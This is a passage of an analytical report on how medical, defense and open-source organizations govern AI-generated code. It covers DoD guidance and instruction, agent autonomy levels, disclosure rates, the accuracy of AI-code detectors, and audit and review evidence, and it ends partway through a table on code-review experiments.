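Innolitics reports that many regulatory consultants consider vibe-coded software inherently unable to get FDA clearance. It compares them to people who once expected the FDA to reject agile development, in which teams work in short cycles. The agile precedent shows that the rules can accommodate new methods, but agile teams still wrote their own code and could explain it.

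### What manufacturers have disclosed

No large device manufacturer appears to have published a policy on AI-generated code. The closest public example is from StarFish Medical, whose developers don't let AI change code without their knowledge and discard any AI-generated code they don't understand, even if it works. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) describes several companies that require internal approval before AI-generated code goes into production, but these companies make embedded software for all kinds of equipment.

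Surveys give very different impressions of how common AI-generated code is. RunSafe, a security company, surveyed more than 200 embedded-software professionals in the US, the UK and Germany (Landon, 2025, *AI Is Accelerating Embedded Software Development, and Organizations Must Evolve Security Practices*). Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that 83% of them had put AI-generated code into production systems, at least in limited cases. That figure combines medical devices with cars, factories and power grids, so the medical share could be much lower. In a survey for Propel Software, reported by the trade magazine 24x7, only 24% of device companies used AI in their product processes at all.

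No public recall appears to name AI-generated code as the cause. This is only slightly reassuring, because the FDA's recall records list causes such as "software design" and have no category for AI-generated code. A manufacturer that kept no record of how it used its coding assistant might not know whether such code was the cause either.

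## What do defense organizations allow?

The US Department of Defense now requires a record of which AI models helped write or test its software, which device makers do not have to keep. It allows AI to write code in which a fault could kill someone, as long as a person reviews and approves the change. However, the department's draft guidance for developers advises against letting AI write such code at all.

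The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and so do its recent documents.

### The tools the Pentagon tried to buy

On February 19, 2026, the Pentagon's AI office and the Army asked companies to offer commercial AI coding tools, MeriTalk reports. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users*, officials wanted both assistants inside developers' code editors and agents that carry out several steps from the command line. The tools had to serve tens of thousands of people, work on networks with no outside connection, and show which code AI had generated.

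The Army canceled the whole call on April 20. Army Contracting Command's notice, *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026), gives no reason, and no replacement or contract award for coding tools appears to have followed.

The department has instead expanded GenAI.mil, a chat portal meant for more than three million troops, civilian staff and contractors. The portal opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). These models can write code, but the department's guidance recommends against generating code in a separate chat window because that leaves no record of where the code came from. Individual software teams may have better tools of their own.

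Anthropic's Claude was supposed to join the portal too. The company insisted on contract terms barring Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. Early in 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal. A team that depends on one company's coding agent could lose it at short notice for reasons unrelated to the code.

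### What the draft guidance advises

The *AI4SDLC DoD CIO Guidance* (2025), from the office of the Department of Defense's chief information officer, covers AI across the software development life cycle. The office publishes it on code.mil as a set of documents called plays. The *Play* on code completion and generation is marked as a draft that shouldn't be disseminated yet, although anyone can read it. It covers assistants that a developer directs, and other plays cover autonomous agents.

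The play accepts AI for scripts that set up cloud servers, first drafts of tests, documentation and repetitive code such as data mapping. It urges caution when AI restructures existing code. It advises that AI should generally not write or modify code in these areas:

- authentication and authorization, which control who can get into a system and what they can do there
- cryptography
- safety- or mission-critical software, including weapons
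- export-controlled or classified work

Where AI may write code, the recommended process is roughly this:

1. The developer uses an approved tool, and the team saves the prompt, the model and the version of the output with the commit or build number.
2. A comment in the code marks it as generated.
3. A script on the developer's machine warns about AI-generated code that lacks a tag or a review, or blocks the commit.
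4. Automated systems run unit and integration tests, scan the code for security flaws both at rest and while it runs, and look for license problems.
5. A person reviews the logic, the limits it has to handle and how well it fits the mission.

The blocking script can act only on code it can detect as AI-generated. An editor plug-in could record its own suggestions, but code pasted from a chat window looks the same as code someone typed.

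The saved prompt won't reliably reproduce the code, but the record would let a team find the code that a flawed model wrote. The Linux tags also made this possible when they still included the model's name.

Passing the tests in step 4 is weak evidence if AI also wrote the tests. Code.mil's *Play* on testing warns of "hallucinated assertions", tests that check for something nobody required.

### Reviewing code it may not write

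The code-generation play lets AI review code in some of the areas where it shouldn't write any. Suppose an engineer writes the check that a drone uses to confirm that a command came from its real operator. Each command carries a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute:

```c
accept = same_bytes(received_tag, expected_tag, received_length);
```

The function compares only as many bytes as the drone received. If an attacker sends an empty tag, the function compares nothing, finds no difference and accepts the command. Intel fixed a very similar fault in 2017, after people found that an empty login response gave access to the remote-management feature of many business computers.

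A model might well spot this fault, and the guidance would allow the engineer to ask it, but she would have to write the correction herself. If she pasted in a corrected line from the model's report, AI would have written authentication code. Arguably it would not have if she understood the problem and typed the same line herself, even though the drone would run identical code.

There is still a reason to treat AI reviewers and AI authors differently. An author can add new faults, while a reviewer that misses a fault leaves the code no worse than before, provided people keep reviewing as carefully as they did without AI. A team that drops a human reviewer because the model found nothing may end up with more faults.

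The plays also conflict on whether AI should write authentication code. Code.mil's *Play* on the AI autonomy continuum lists this among the best uses for AI tools that a person triggers and checks, but the other play gives grounds to object. Both plays say that in cryptography AI should only help with review.

### What the binding instruction requires

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01, 2026) is the stronger authority because every part of the department must follow it or request an exception. It took effect on September 8 and comes from the same office as the plays.

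The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", so nobody may assume it is correct, and it must go through the same or similar review and security testing as handwritten code. Reviewers have to look for vulnerabilities, safety problems, subtle bugs, license obligations and possible copying, though they can't detect copying any more reliably than QEMU's maintainers can. Developers remain fully accountable. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be in trouble if things go badly, but the AI rules don't name a penalty.

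A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. The AI rules don't require a reviewer other than the developer who prompted the model. Aviation's strictest levels require an independent check, and most banks would too.

Under the binding rule, a model could therefore write the drone's authentication check if a person approved it. The draft guidance would have the engineer write the check herself, which would also satisfy the binding rule. A program office could make the guidance mandatory for its own team.

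The instruction doesn't apply to software that the department funds as research or early prototypes until it enters procurement or operational use. A prototype could therefore reach that point with large amounts of AI-generated code and no record of which models produced it. The team would then have to reconstruct the record or start again.

### Deciding what is critical

How strict either text is depends on which components count as critical. For mission-critical functions, the instruction refers program offices to an older instruction, DoDI 5200.44, and to the analysis that defense programs already do under it.

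The office lists the system's missions, then the functions each mission needs, then the hardware and software that perform or protect those functions. It rates each component by the effect its failure would have, from total mission failure to a negligible effect. The components whose failure would have the worst effects get extra protection.

The office analyzes safety separately under a military standard, MIL-STD-882E. It considers how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that can kill people before anyone has time to intervene gets the highest rating, and engineers must then analyze its code as well as its requirements, design and tests.

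In this invented example, an Army office is buying a gun that tracks and shoots down drones:

| Component | What a fault could do | Draft guidance | Binding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock conversion for the tracker | The gun aims at the wrong place | A person writes it | AI may write it if a person approves |
| Operator login | An intruder takes control of the gun | A person writes it | AI may write it if a person approves |
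| Symbols on the operator's screen | A friendly aircraft looks hostile | A person writes it | AI may write it if a person approves |
| Monthly list of spare parts | Parts arrive late | AI may write it, and a person reviews it | AI may write it, with the review that handwritten code gets |

The clock conversion is the easiest to get wrong. It might be three lines that turn tenths of a second into seconds, so it looks like the repetitive code that the guidance allows AI to write. The Patriot battery that failed in 1991 had a fault in this kind of calculation. After 100 hours, its clock was off by about a third of a second, and a Scud missile travels more than 500 meters in that time.

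The spare-parts list may also cause harm. If it runs on the same computer as the tracker and uses up the memory, the gun could stop tracking. The office would have to run the two separately or rate both as critical.

The people who assign these ratings also want the software delivered, and a low rating gives them more freedom to use AI. A senior official normally approves the program's protection plan but is unlikely to notice a three-line function.

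The two texts also differ in which code they restrict. The guidance keeps AI from writing mission-critical code, while the instruction requires human approval only for changes critical to security or safety. Suppose a fault in a reconnaissance drone's camera software causes the drone to return without pictures. The mission has failed, but nobody was in danger and no intruder got in. The instruction still requires protection that matches the component's importance, but it doesn't specifically require a person to approve an AI-generated change to that software.

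### Limits on agents

Code.mil's *Play* on agentic workflows gives agents six levels of autonomy, which a team chooses separately for each task:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice |
| 1 | Draft code that a person applies by hand |
| 2 | Propose a complete change and a test plan |
| 3 | Run commands within set limits, such as a sealed-off environment |
| 4 | Open a pull request, but not merge it |
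| 5 | Merge and deploy by itself, which the play doesn't recommend for most environments |

The right autonomy level also depends on how sensitive the data is. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level, from IL2 for the least sensitive information to IL6 for classified information up to Secret. Above IL2, the play recommends that teams use only autonomy levels 0 and 1, at which an agent can't edit files, until they have tested their controls.

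The February call was for command-line agents on systems approved for IL5. If the purchase had gone ahead, teams that followed the guidance would have had to start with most of the agents' abilities switched off. The binding instruction does not set levels of autonomy and requires a person to approve security- and safety-critical changes however much the agent did on its own.

### Classified and export-controlled code

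All three models on GenAI.mil are cleared for IL5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Teams can't use them on classified code. For that, they need a model installed on a classified network, which is probably one reason the February call was for tools that run without an outside connection.

The instruction bars people from putting any non-public code, script or technical document into a generative AI service unless the service is on the department's own systems and has its approval. The ban covers an unpublished payroll script as well as missile guidance code. Suppliers of approved tools must guarantee by contract that they won't use the department's data or prompts to train outside models, and must let officials audit how people use the tools.

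Export controls can apply to unclassified code. Under US arms rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. A prompt sent to a service with foreign staff or servers might therefore break the law. Under the draft guidance, developers should not enter controlled technical data into any commercial AI tool.

The instruction is unclear about contractors' own computers. It requires a tool to be on the department's systems, which, taken literally, would stop a missile maker from using an approved model on the company's network. But the same sentence cites an older instruction about outside systems that hold the department's unclassified information, so this restriction may be unintended.

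### The services and the allies

The Army, Navy and Air Force must follow the instruction, and a service that wants to do less needs an exception. Officials' remarks aren't binding, but they give some idea of practice. Kurt Jarvis, chief technology officer of an Air Force software directorate, says that AI hasn't changed the service's engineering standards and that existing automated checks remain the basis for judging AI-generated code. GovCIO Media's *Air Force Software Official* reports that he would rather use AI to find and reuse trusted code than to write more code.

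Reusing old code avoids some of the problems with new AI-generated code, but old code can fail in a new setting. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after software reused from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4 couldn't handle the new rocket's speed.

Another Air Force office, which handles personnel, seems more interested in new code. In December 2025 it asked companies, in *AI-Powered Software Development and Modernization* (2025), what they could offer in AI-assisted and "fully autonomous" coding. The request was market research, so it didn't authorize anyone to use such tools.

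Allied policy mostly covers AI inside military systems. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI use include accountability and traceability, which could extend to coding tools, but they contain no rules for accepting a patch. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, from 2024, is more detailed and makes named officials responsible for AI risks, mainly in AI-enabled systems. Canada's government has sought suppliers through a CanadaBuys tender, *Artificial intelligence-enabled software development applied to information technologies*, which closed in July but is not a policy on what code to accept.

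### What contractors have to disclose

The instruction is addressed to the department, so a company's duties depend on its contract. But the department's software rules cover software that others develop on its behalf, and a program office can't meet them without information from its contractor. It needs:

- the AI models and versions that the contractor used to generate or test the software, along with "significant datasets"
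- a software bill of materials
- evidence of how the contractor built the software and where its parts came from
- prompt reports of critical vulnerabilities, or ones that attackers are already exploiting

The contractor doesn't have to identify each AI-generated line, so a record that names a model doesn't show whether the model wrote 1% of the code or 90%. The comments and commit tags described in the draft guidance would show this, but a contractor has to add them only if its contract requires them.

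A contractor can list the data it used to test the software, but if "datasets" also covers what the model learned from, the contractor usually can't list that, because AI companies disclose little about their training data. The record will probably also miss AI-generated code in outside components. For example, a contractor that ships Linux can list it in the bill of materials, but the Linux developers no longer label AI-assisted changes.

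The agent play also recommends that each program specify which approvals of AI-generated work must come from government staff and which can come from the contractor. Otherwise, the company that prompted the model might also be the only one to judge the result.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress directs the department to exclude AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. Those requirements can later go into contracts. These provisions can limit which models a contractor uses to write code, but they don't set a standard for AI-generated code.

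An older standard contract clause also bars contractors from delivering someone else's copyrighted software unless they have obtained the necessary license for the government or the contracting officer agrees in writing. A contractor whose model has copied a function may not know there is anything to disclose. Deliberately hiding AI use is riskier in defense contracting than in Linux, where a contributor who left out a label risked little more than annoying a maintainer. A company that knowingly gives the government a false record can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act if the falsehood matters to payment.

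## Can anyone tell whether the rules are being followed?

A false record can cost a defense contractor triple damages, but only if somebody discovers it. Reading the code is rarely enough to tell whether AI wrote it. An organization can also rely on the contributor to disclose AI use, the coding tool to record it, or a detector to infer it from the code. But contributors often don't disclose it, many tools leave no record, and detectors make too many mistakes to justify punishing anyone based on their results alone.

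### What contributors admit

*Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) found Assisted-by lines on 31 of 14,251 Linux commits, about 0.2%. Torvalds had merged the rule calling for these lines only two months before that release, so developers had probably written many of the patches before the rule existed. Corbet still thought many contributors were leaving out the line when they should have included it. In July he counted 706 commits with the line in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He told his fellow developers that they should either get serious about enforcing the rule or drop it. By October the share had reached about 10%, and the developers dropped the rule.

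The increase could mean that more people were obeying the rule or that more people were using AI. Working out how many complied would require knowing how many patches AI had helped with. If AI helped with 15% of patches in October, two-thirds of the AI-assisted patches carried the line, but if it helped with 50%, only a fifth did. The rules also allowed some omissions. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* points out that the guidelines exempted trivial uses and that a maintainer who cleaned up a generated patch by hand didn't have to mention it.

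Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, compared how often contributors disclose AI use with how often people say they use it. In the median quantum-computing project, 0.43% of this year's pull requests disclosed AI use. But in a survey of the quantum software community, 715 of the 917 people who answered a question about AI (78%) said they used it for quantum tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because those tasks included reading research papers and the respondents weren't necessarily the people who sent the pull requests. Only three of the 11 quantum projects asked about AI in their pull request templates, so contributors who didn't disclose AI use often broke no rule.

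The study's eight other scientific Python projects are a better test, because all of them asked contributors to disclose AI use. Their median disclosure rate was 4.56%, or fewer than one pull request in 20. It would be surprising if AI had helped with so few. A high rate can also come mostly from one conscientious person. In one project, half of this year's commits carried a disclosure, but one maintainer had written 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

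Students seem to behave much the same way. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) followed three successive classes of a prototyping course. Their use of AI grew faster than their explicit crediting of it, which remained a minority practice.

### The kernel patch that surprised its maintainer

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that a language model had written all of a patch that went into Linux 6.15, including the description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch. The maintainer who merged it learned of the model's role from *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) and complained in the article's comments. He had thought the patch looked like a script's output and had considered asking Levin, but never did. He had trusted it as Levin's own work and would have examined it more closely if he had known that a model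 wrote it.

The patch had a minor bug. It switched a lookup table to the kernel's standard code for such tables but dropped a marker that places the table in memory beside other data that rarely changes. The marker affects only speed, and one commenter thought removing it might even help. But the patch description didn't mention the removal, and the maintainer said Levin wouldn't have made such a change without mentioning it. Levin, who had written the standard table code, also missed the problem.

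Levin broke no rule, since the kernel did not require AI disclosure at the time. In his defense, he said that developers had been sending patches from automatic tools for over a decade without a special tag. The maintainer replied that those developers almost always mention in the patch description that a script made the patch.

An expert reviewer correctly suspected that a tool had written the patch, and merged it anyway. His suspicion was confirmed only because Levin was happy to talk about it. Disclosing the tool's use would have brought a harder review, so someone might prefer to keep quiet.

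### What the tools record

A record that the tool makes automatically doesn't depend on the contributor's memory or honesty. Claude Code adds a co-author line to its commits by default, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports 7,786,771 such commits, made by 185,517 authors over 13 months. Some projects ask for more detail. Hora and colleagues describe instructions in the Python project shap for Claude to track whether it wrote something independently, followed a person's directions or only gave advice.

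A commit without such a mark may still contain AI-generated code, for example when a developer commits an agent's work by hand. Inline suggestions also leave no trace, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), and a squash merge, which combines a pull request's commits into one, can erase existing marks.

Different tools also leave different traces. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories. These are some of their counts for December 2024:

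| Tool | Projects with its configuration file | Commits with its mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | 318,745 | 385,668 |
| GitHub Copilot | 92,276 | Under 0.5% of commits |
| Cursor | 28,909 | 0 |
| Aider | 4 | 25,215 |

A search of commits alone would find no Cursor use and very little use of OpenAI's Codex, even though Codex opens a great many pull requests. A search for configuration files alone would miss nearly all Aider use. Even for a single tool, one method can miss most of the commits. By October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus had found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining methods, but a search for the tool's own account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

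A configuration file proves only that someone set up the tool. In the April 2026 data, about 36% of the projects with Claude's files had no commit that the researchers could attribute to Claude.

In a project that bans AI-generated code, the marks that AI tools leave mostly reveal people who didn't know about the rule or forgot to turn the marks off. Anyone who wants to hide AI use can delete a line of text. An employer can detect AI use more reliably because it can choose which tools its developers have and keep the tools' logs on its own servers.

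### What a detector can infer

If nobody discloses that AI was used and the tool leaves no trace, the code itself is the only evidence. Detectors look for statistical patterns in how a model names variables, writes comments or chooses the next word. Code has fewer of these patterns than prose because the grammar of a programming language leaves fewer choices. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that seven detectors made for ordinary text performed poorly on code.

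Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) built *AICD Bench*, the largest test so far of AI-code detectors, with two million samples, 77 models and nine programming languages. They trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on less familiar code. Their measure, macro-F1, reflects how well a detector finds samples of each kind without mislabeling others, and gives human and AI code equal weight. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scored about 0.46 on the whole test.

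| Code in the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Puzzle solutions in the same three languages | 0.63 |
| Puzzle solutions in new languages | 0.42 |
| Research code and general software in the same languages | 0.20 |
| Research code and general software in new languages | 0.21 |

The detectors did much worse than guessing on the kind of code found in real projects. That can happen when a detector gives one answer most of the time and that answer is usually wrong. C, the main language of Linux and of many devices, was among the new languages. The benchmark left out samples shorter than six lines, so it wouldn't have included a fix as small as Maria's driver patch.

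Detectors have more trouble with code that a model has edited. In a separate test with four categories, the best detector correctly labeled 77% of the human code and 78% of the fully AI-generated code, but only 39% of the hybrid code, which people had written and a model had then rewritten or completed. It labeled most of the remaining hybrid code as fully AI-generated. That error would matter to a project that asks contributors how much AI they used, though it might not matter to one that bans any AI output.

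Some human-written samples were labeled AI-generated by every detector, while no AI-generated sample was missed by all of them. Orel and colleagues found no consistent signs of AI style in those human-written samples, but the code was unlike the human code in the training data.

Detectors also have trouble with new models. When they had to name the family of models behind a sample, their average score fell from 0.15 for models they had trained on to 0.05 for other models from the same families. In an earlier benchmark that Orel and colleagues cite, detectors scored above 0.80 on unfamiliar models, but they only had to tell whether code was written by a human or an AI.

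Djire (2026) argues in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* that a detector has a limited useful life because the models it must recognize keep changing. He gave 18 human solutions and 126 AI-generated ones to three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose language models. Two of the dedicated detectors labeled almost everything as AI-generated, including nearly all the human solutions. They still scored 50% for accuracy, the same as random guessing, because half of the samples in each comparison were AI-generated.

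GPT-5-mini did far better when Djire simply asked it who had written the code. It was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had produced the AI samples. But when he told it to consider the code's wording and purpose first, its score for recognizing human code fell from 0.75–0.95 to 0.25–0.40. A result that changes this much with the wording of the prompt shouldn't be the basis for an accusation.

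The experiment doesn't quite prove that detectors lose accuracy over time, because the AI samples came from systems such as StarCoder and Code Llama, which are about as old as the two detectors that failed. Those detectors may never have worked on this sort of code. Neither Djire nor Orel and colleagues tested code from the leading models of late 2026, so the detectors' accuracy on the code that projects now receive is unknown.

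### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the times it flags a patch as AI-written. Suppose a project runs one on 1,000 patches, and it catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 10% of the human-written ones. If fewer than about 110 of the patches are AI-written, most of those it flags will be human-written.

| | If AI wrote 50 of the 1,000 | If AI wrote 300 of the 1,000 |
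|---|---|---|
| AI-written patches flagged | 40 | 240 |
| Human-written patches flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 77% |
| AI-written patches missed | 10 | 60 |

In the first case, the detector wrongly flags a tenth of the 950 human-written patches, or 95, which is more than twice its 40 correct flags. Its error rates are the same in the second case, but there are more AI-written patches to find and fewer human-written ones to flag wrongly. At these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if AI wrote more than about 11% of the patches.

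The best detector in AICD Bench would do worse on the first 1,000 patches. It labeled 97% of AI-generated samples as something other than human, but also 23% of human samples. At those rates it would flag about 49 AI-written patches and 221 human ones, so only 18% of its flags would be right.

If the project banned everyone whose patch the first detector flagged, and each patch came from a different person, it would ban 95 people who had not used AI along with 40 who had. As more people obeyed the ban, there would be fewer AI-written patches to find, so a larger share of the flags would fall on people who followed the rule. For 95% of the flags to be right when AI wrote 50 of the 1,000 patches, the detector could wrongly flag only about one human-written patch in 450.

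Regular contributors are especially likely to be falsely flagged. Someone who writes 20 patches by hand in a year would have an 88% chance of at least one false flag if the errors fell at random. The errors probably aren't random, because some people's style would set off the detector repeatedly. Checking with another detector might not clear them, since every detector that Orel and colleagues tried misclassified some of the same human code.

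Maintainers usually have more information than a detector. They can see that an account is two days old, that a first contribution is 10,000 lines long or that the author's answers make no sense. If half of the patches that already look odd to them are AI-written, 89% of the detector's flags on those patches would be correct. That assumes the detector's error rates stay the same for odd-looking patches, but whatever made a human-written patch look odd to a maintainer might well make the detector flag it too.

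A flag justifies asking the author a question. Under QEMU's rule, maintainers go further and reject contributions they merely suspect of containing AI output. If they are wrong, an honest contributor loses one patch, which is unpleasant but much less serious than being banned or put on a public list that other projects copy.

### Penalties on paper and in practice

Closing pull requests and banning users are the most common penalties in written policies, but no study appears to have counted how often projects impose them. The reported cases, such as curl's bans for worthless reports, mostly involve bad work rather than a proven failure to disclose AI use. According to It's FOSS, Levin agreed to write down the kernel's AI rules but didn't commit to enforcing them. No kernel developer seems to have been penalized just for leaving out an Assisted-by line.

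Some projects have rules that need less proof. The Python library Requests permanently bans accounts that behave like bots, for instance by sending pull requests in bulk, "whether they belong to a human or not". A maintainer can see that behavior without guessing who wrote the code. The computer-vision library kornia asks contributors to say whether their work is human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, but promises not to punish anyone over the blurry line between the last two. By contrast, Hora and Robbes found that maintainers of a collection of security guides from OWASP, a software-security foundation, may close or delete a contribution if its author doesn't declare AI use, though the maintainers can enforce this only if they discover that AI was used.

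After this year's unitaryHACK, an event where volunteers fix problems in quantum software, maintainers told Li and colleagues that finding out how contributors had used AI took time, even when the contributions were otherwise acceptable.

### Does a ban hide what it forbids?

Workers hide AI use from employers too, even though an employer has more power over its developers than a project has over volunteers. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden it and presented the output as their own. Almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. The survey covered all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show how common this is among programmers, or among those who work on weapons.

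Sandelin argued in March 2026 that defense organizations can't enforce a ban on AI-generated code and that trying makes them less safe. One of his reasons is that code carries no watermark, and a function is the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Microsoft's chief executive has said that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories, a figure that outsiders can't check. Sandelin reasons that if Microsoft can't trace that code afterwards, its military customers certainly can't.

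Sandelin also argues that employers who ban AI end up rewarding developers who ignore the ban, since they finish sooner than colleagues who obey it. Because these developers have to hide their AI use, nobody logs it, gives the code extra review or knows which code to check if a model turns out to be compromised. He would drop the ban and require records from the tools themselves, even if those records were imperfect. He says that most developers in surveys use AI whatever their employer's policy is, but he gives no figures, and many of those employers presumably allow it.

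Kernel developers had a similar worry. Corbet reported in 2025 that Mark Brown feared people would use AI silently regardless of the rules, and saw this as a reason to encourage openness.

Linux's experience supports only half of this. People did use AI without saying so, but the project allowed it, so Levin had no ban to fear. Lifting a ban removes one reason for secrecy but leaves others, such as fear of a harder review, embarrassment, or the belief that a model is just another tool whose use is nobody else's business. An organization that permits AI without building the records Sandelin wants may know no more about its use than it did before.

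A rule can also deter people without catching many of them. Suppose developers would openly use AI for 60 of every 100 changes to a weapon's software if the office allowed it, and a ban reduces that to 20 hidden ones. If each hidden change is three times as risky because it misses the extra checks, the total risk stays the same. If it is only twice as risky, the ban cuts the total by a third. The ban reduces risk only if it cuts AI use by a larger factor than secrecy raises the risk of each change, and nobody has measured either factor. Secrecy should add less risk where all code gets strict checks anyway, as in aviation.

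A ban also settles who is to blame. A developer who uses a model despite the ban and ships a fault has not only made a mistake but broken a rule she knew about, so her employer can discipline her without proving that the model caused the fault. But the employer can only assign blame after the failure, and somebody still has to find out what happened.

In open-source projects, the most practical benefit of a ban may be that reviewers can reject patches quickly. When a contributor admits to using AI, or obviously has, a Zig maintainer can close the pull request without debating whether the patch is good. This benefit doesn't depend on catching everyone, so Sandelin's objection hardly affects it. The objection would matter more to a defense ministry that had promised its soldiers software with no AI-generated code.

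No one could keep such a promise for a whole weapon system, which probably includes Linux and hundreds of other outside components. A ban on one function is more realistic. If four engineers write a drone's authentication check on a closed network with no language model, in a building that doesn't allow phones, the office doesn't need to detect AI-generated code because the engineers have no easy way to produce it.

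## What do auditors check, and does human review catch the faults?

Few organizations can put their developers in a sealed building, so auditors mostly work from records. Good records can show that an organization followed its process, but they are weak evidence that the code is correct. Most policies rely on a person reading the code to check that, and in experiments people miss many of the faults. AI reviewers catch a useful share of faults but also miss many. Formal proof is stronger evidence than either kind of review, but it covers only the properties that someone has specified.

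### What the records prove

Suppose Priya's payment change goes live with its fault, which makes a customer pay twice if the network's reply gets lost. An auditor happens to pick the change that day, before anyone has complained, and asks for all the bank's records on it. The records are complete and genuine.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Someone using the reviewer's account approved this version at a certain time | Whether the reviewer read the code |
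| Test results | This version passed these tests | Whether any test simulated a lost reply |
| Tool and prompt log | Priya asked a particular model for a retry and got this text back | Whether she also used a tool that the bank doesn't log |
| Software bill of materials | The program contains these libraries and versions | Who wrote the bank's own code, and whether any of it works |
| Signed build provenance | This build system made the program from this version of the source | Whether the source is correct, and who or what wrote it |

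The auditor would find nothing wrong, and customers would go on paying twice.

Auditors can detect some rushed reviews by comparing submission and approval times. If a reviewer approved 600 lines four minutes after they were submitted, he can't have read them properly unless he had seen an earlier draft. A long gap is less informative, because a change that waited two days for approval may have had a two-minute review.

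Auditors also look at only a sample of changes. If reviewers approve 1% of changes without reading them, a random sample of 25 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of those changes, and the auditor would still have to recognize that it was approved unread. Auditors would be more likely to find such changes if they sampled large changes that were approved quickly.

### Signed provenance

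SLSA is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way to the user. Under its Build Track, the build system compiles a particular version of the source and computes a fingerprint of the result, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs a statement linking that fingerprint to the source version and the build steps. Before installing the program, a customer checks the signature and recomputes the fingerprint to confirm that it matches the one in the statement.

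Checking provenance works well against some real attacks. In 2021 an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that customers of Codecov, a testing company, downloaded directly. Provenance would have shown that the new file didn't come from the expected source and build system.

A provenance check would have helped less against a trusted insider. Jia Tan kept one piece of the xz backdoor out of the public source and put it only in the release files he packaged himself. The check could have exposed that mismatch. But as a maintainer, he could have put the piece in the source too, and the source and release files would have matched.

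SLSA explicitly does not cover whether developers followed secure coding practices. It also rates each component separately, so a product can reach the highest build level while the libraries inside it have no level. Version 1.2 added a Source Track, which covers how changes get into the source. Organizations can use the specification to require two people to review every production change, but a bank would still have to make sure that the second reviewer is a person and not another of Priya's agents.

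DoD's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, part of the draft defense guidance, recommends frameworks like this one to provide provenance "even for AI-generated code". These frameworks do trace the route from source to finished program, but an investigator still needs the prompt logs to find out which model wrote a function.

### What the audit standards cover

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from NIST, the US standards agency, lists practices such as protecting code from tampering and finding vulnerabilities before release. Software buyers can use it to set requirements for suppliers. It describes results and leaves the methods open, so it applies to AI-generated code without having to name it.

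*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft update published in December 2025, adds two practices and revises the examples for several existing ones. One new practice is about improving the development process over time, and the other is about reliable software updates. Neither new practice is about AI-generated code. The news section of NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still showed no final version in April 2026.

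NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI-specific practices to the framework for companies that develop AI models, though an auditor could easily mistake it for a rule on coding assistants. The 2022 edition of ISO 27001, the information-security standard that many suppliers are certified to, came out a month before ChatGPT and has no clause on AI-generated code. Auditors can still ask about such code under general headings like change control.

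### Whether anyone reviewed the code

Records can at least show whether a review took place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review. When reviews did happen, AI agents did most of the reviewing. People often took part by instructing an agent rather than assessing the code themselves, so counting human comments can overstate human oversight.

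*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives a better picture for open-source AI research projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active people cause it. The rate fell below 30% among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents.

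### Two older experiments

Code review was unreliable well before language models. For a 2013 paper, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. According to Sandelin, the average developer found 33% of the flaws, and one in five found none. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better at it, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

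Sandelin then implies that the same experiment showed reviewers did eight times better when told to focus on security. That result comes from a different study, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 150 people, mostly professional software engineers, 160 lines of Java with two planted flaws. They told some participants to look for security problems and gave others no special instructions.

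| Planted flaw | Found without the instruction | Found with it |
|---|---|---|
| An error message that writes personal data to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
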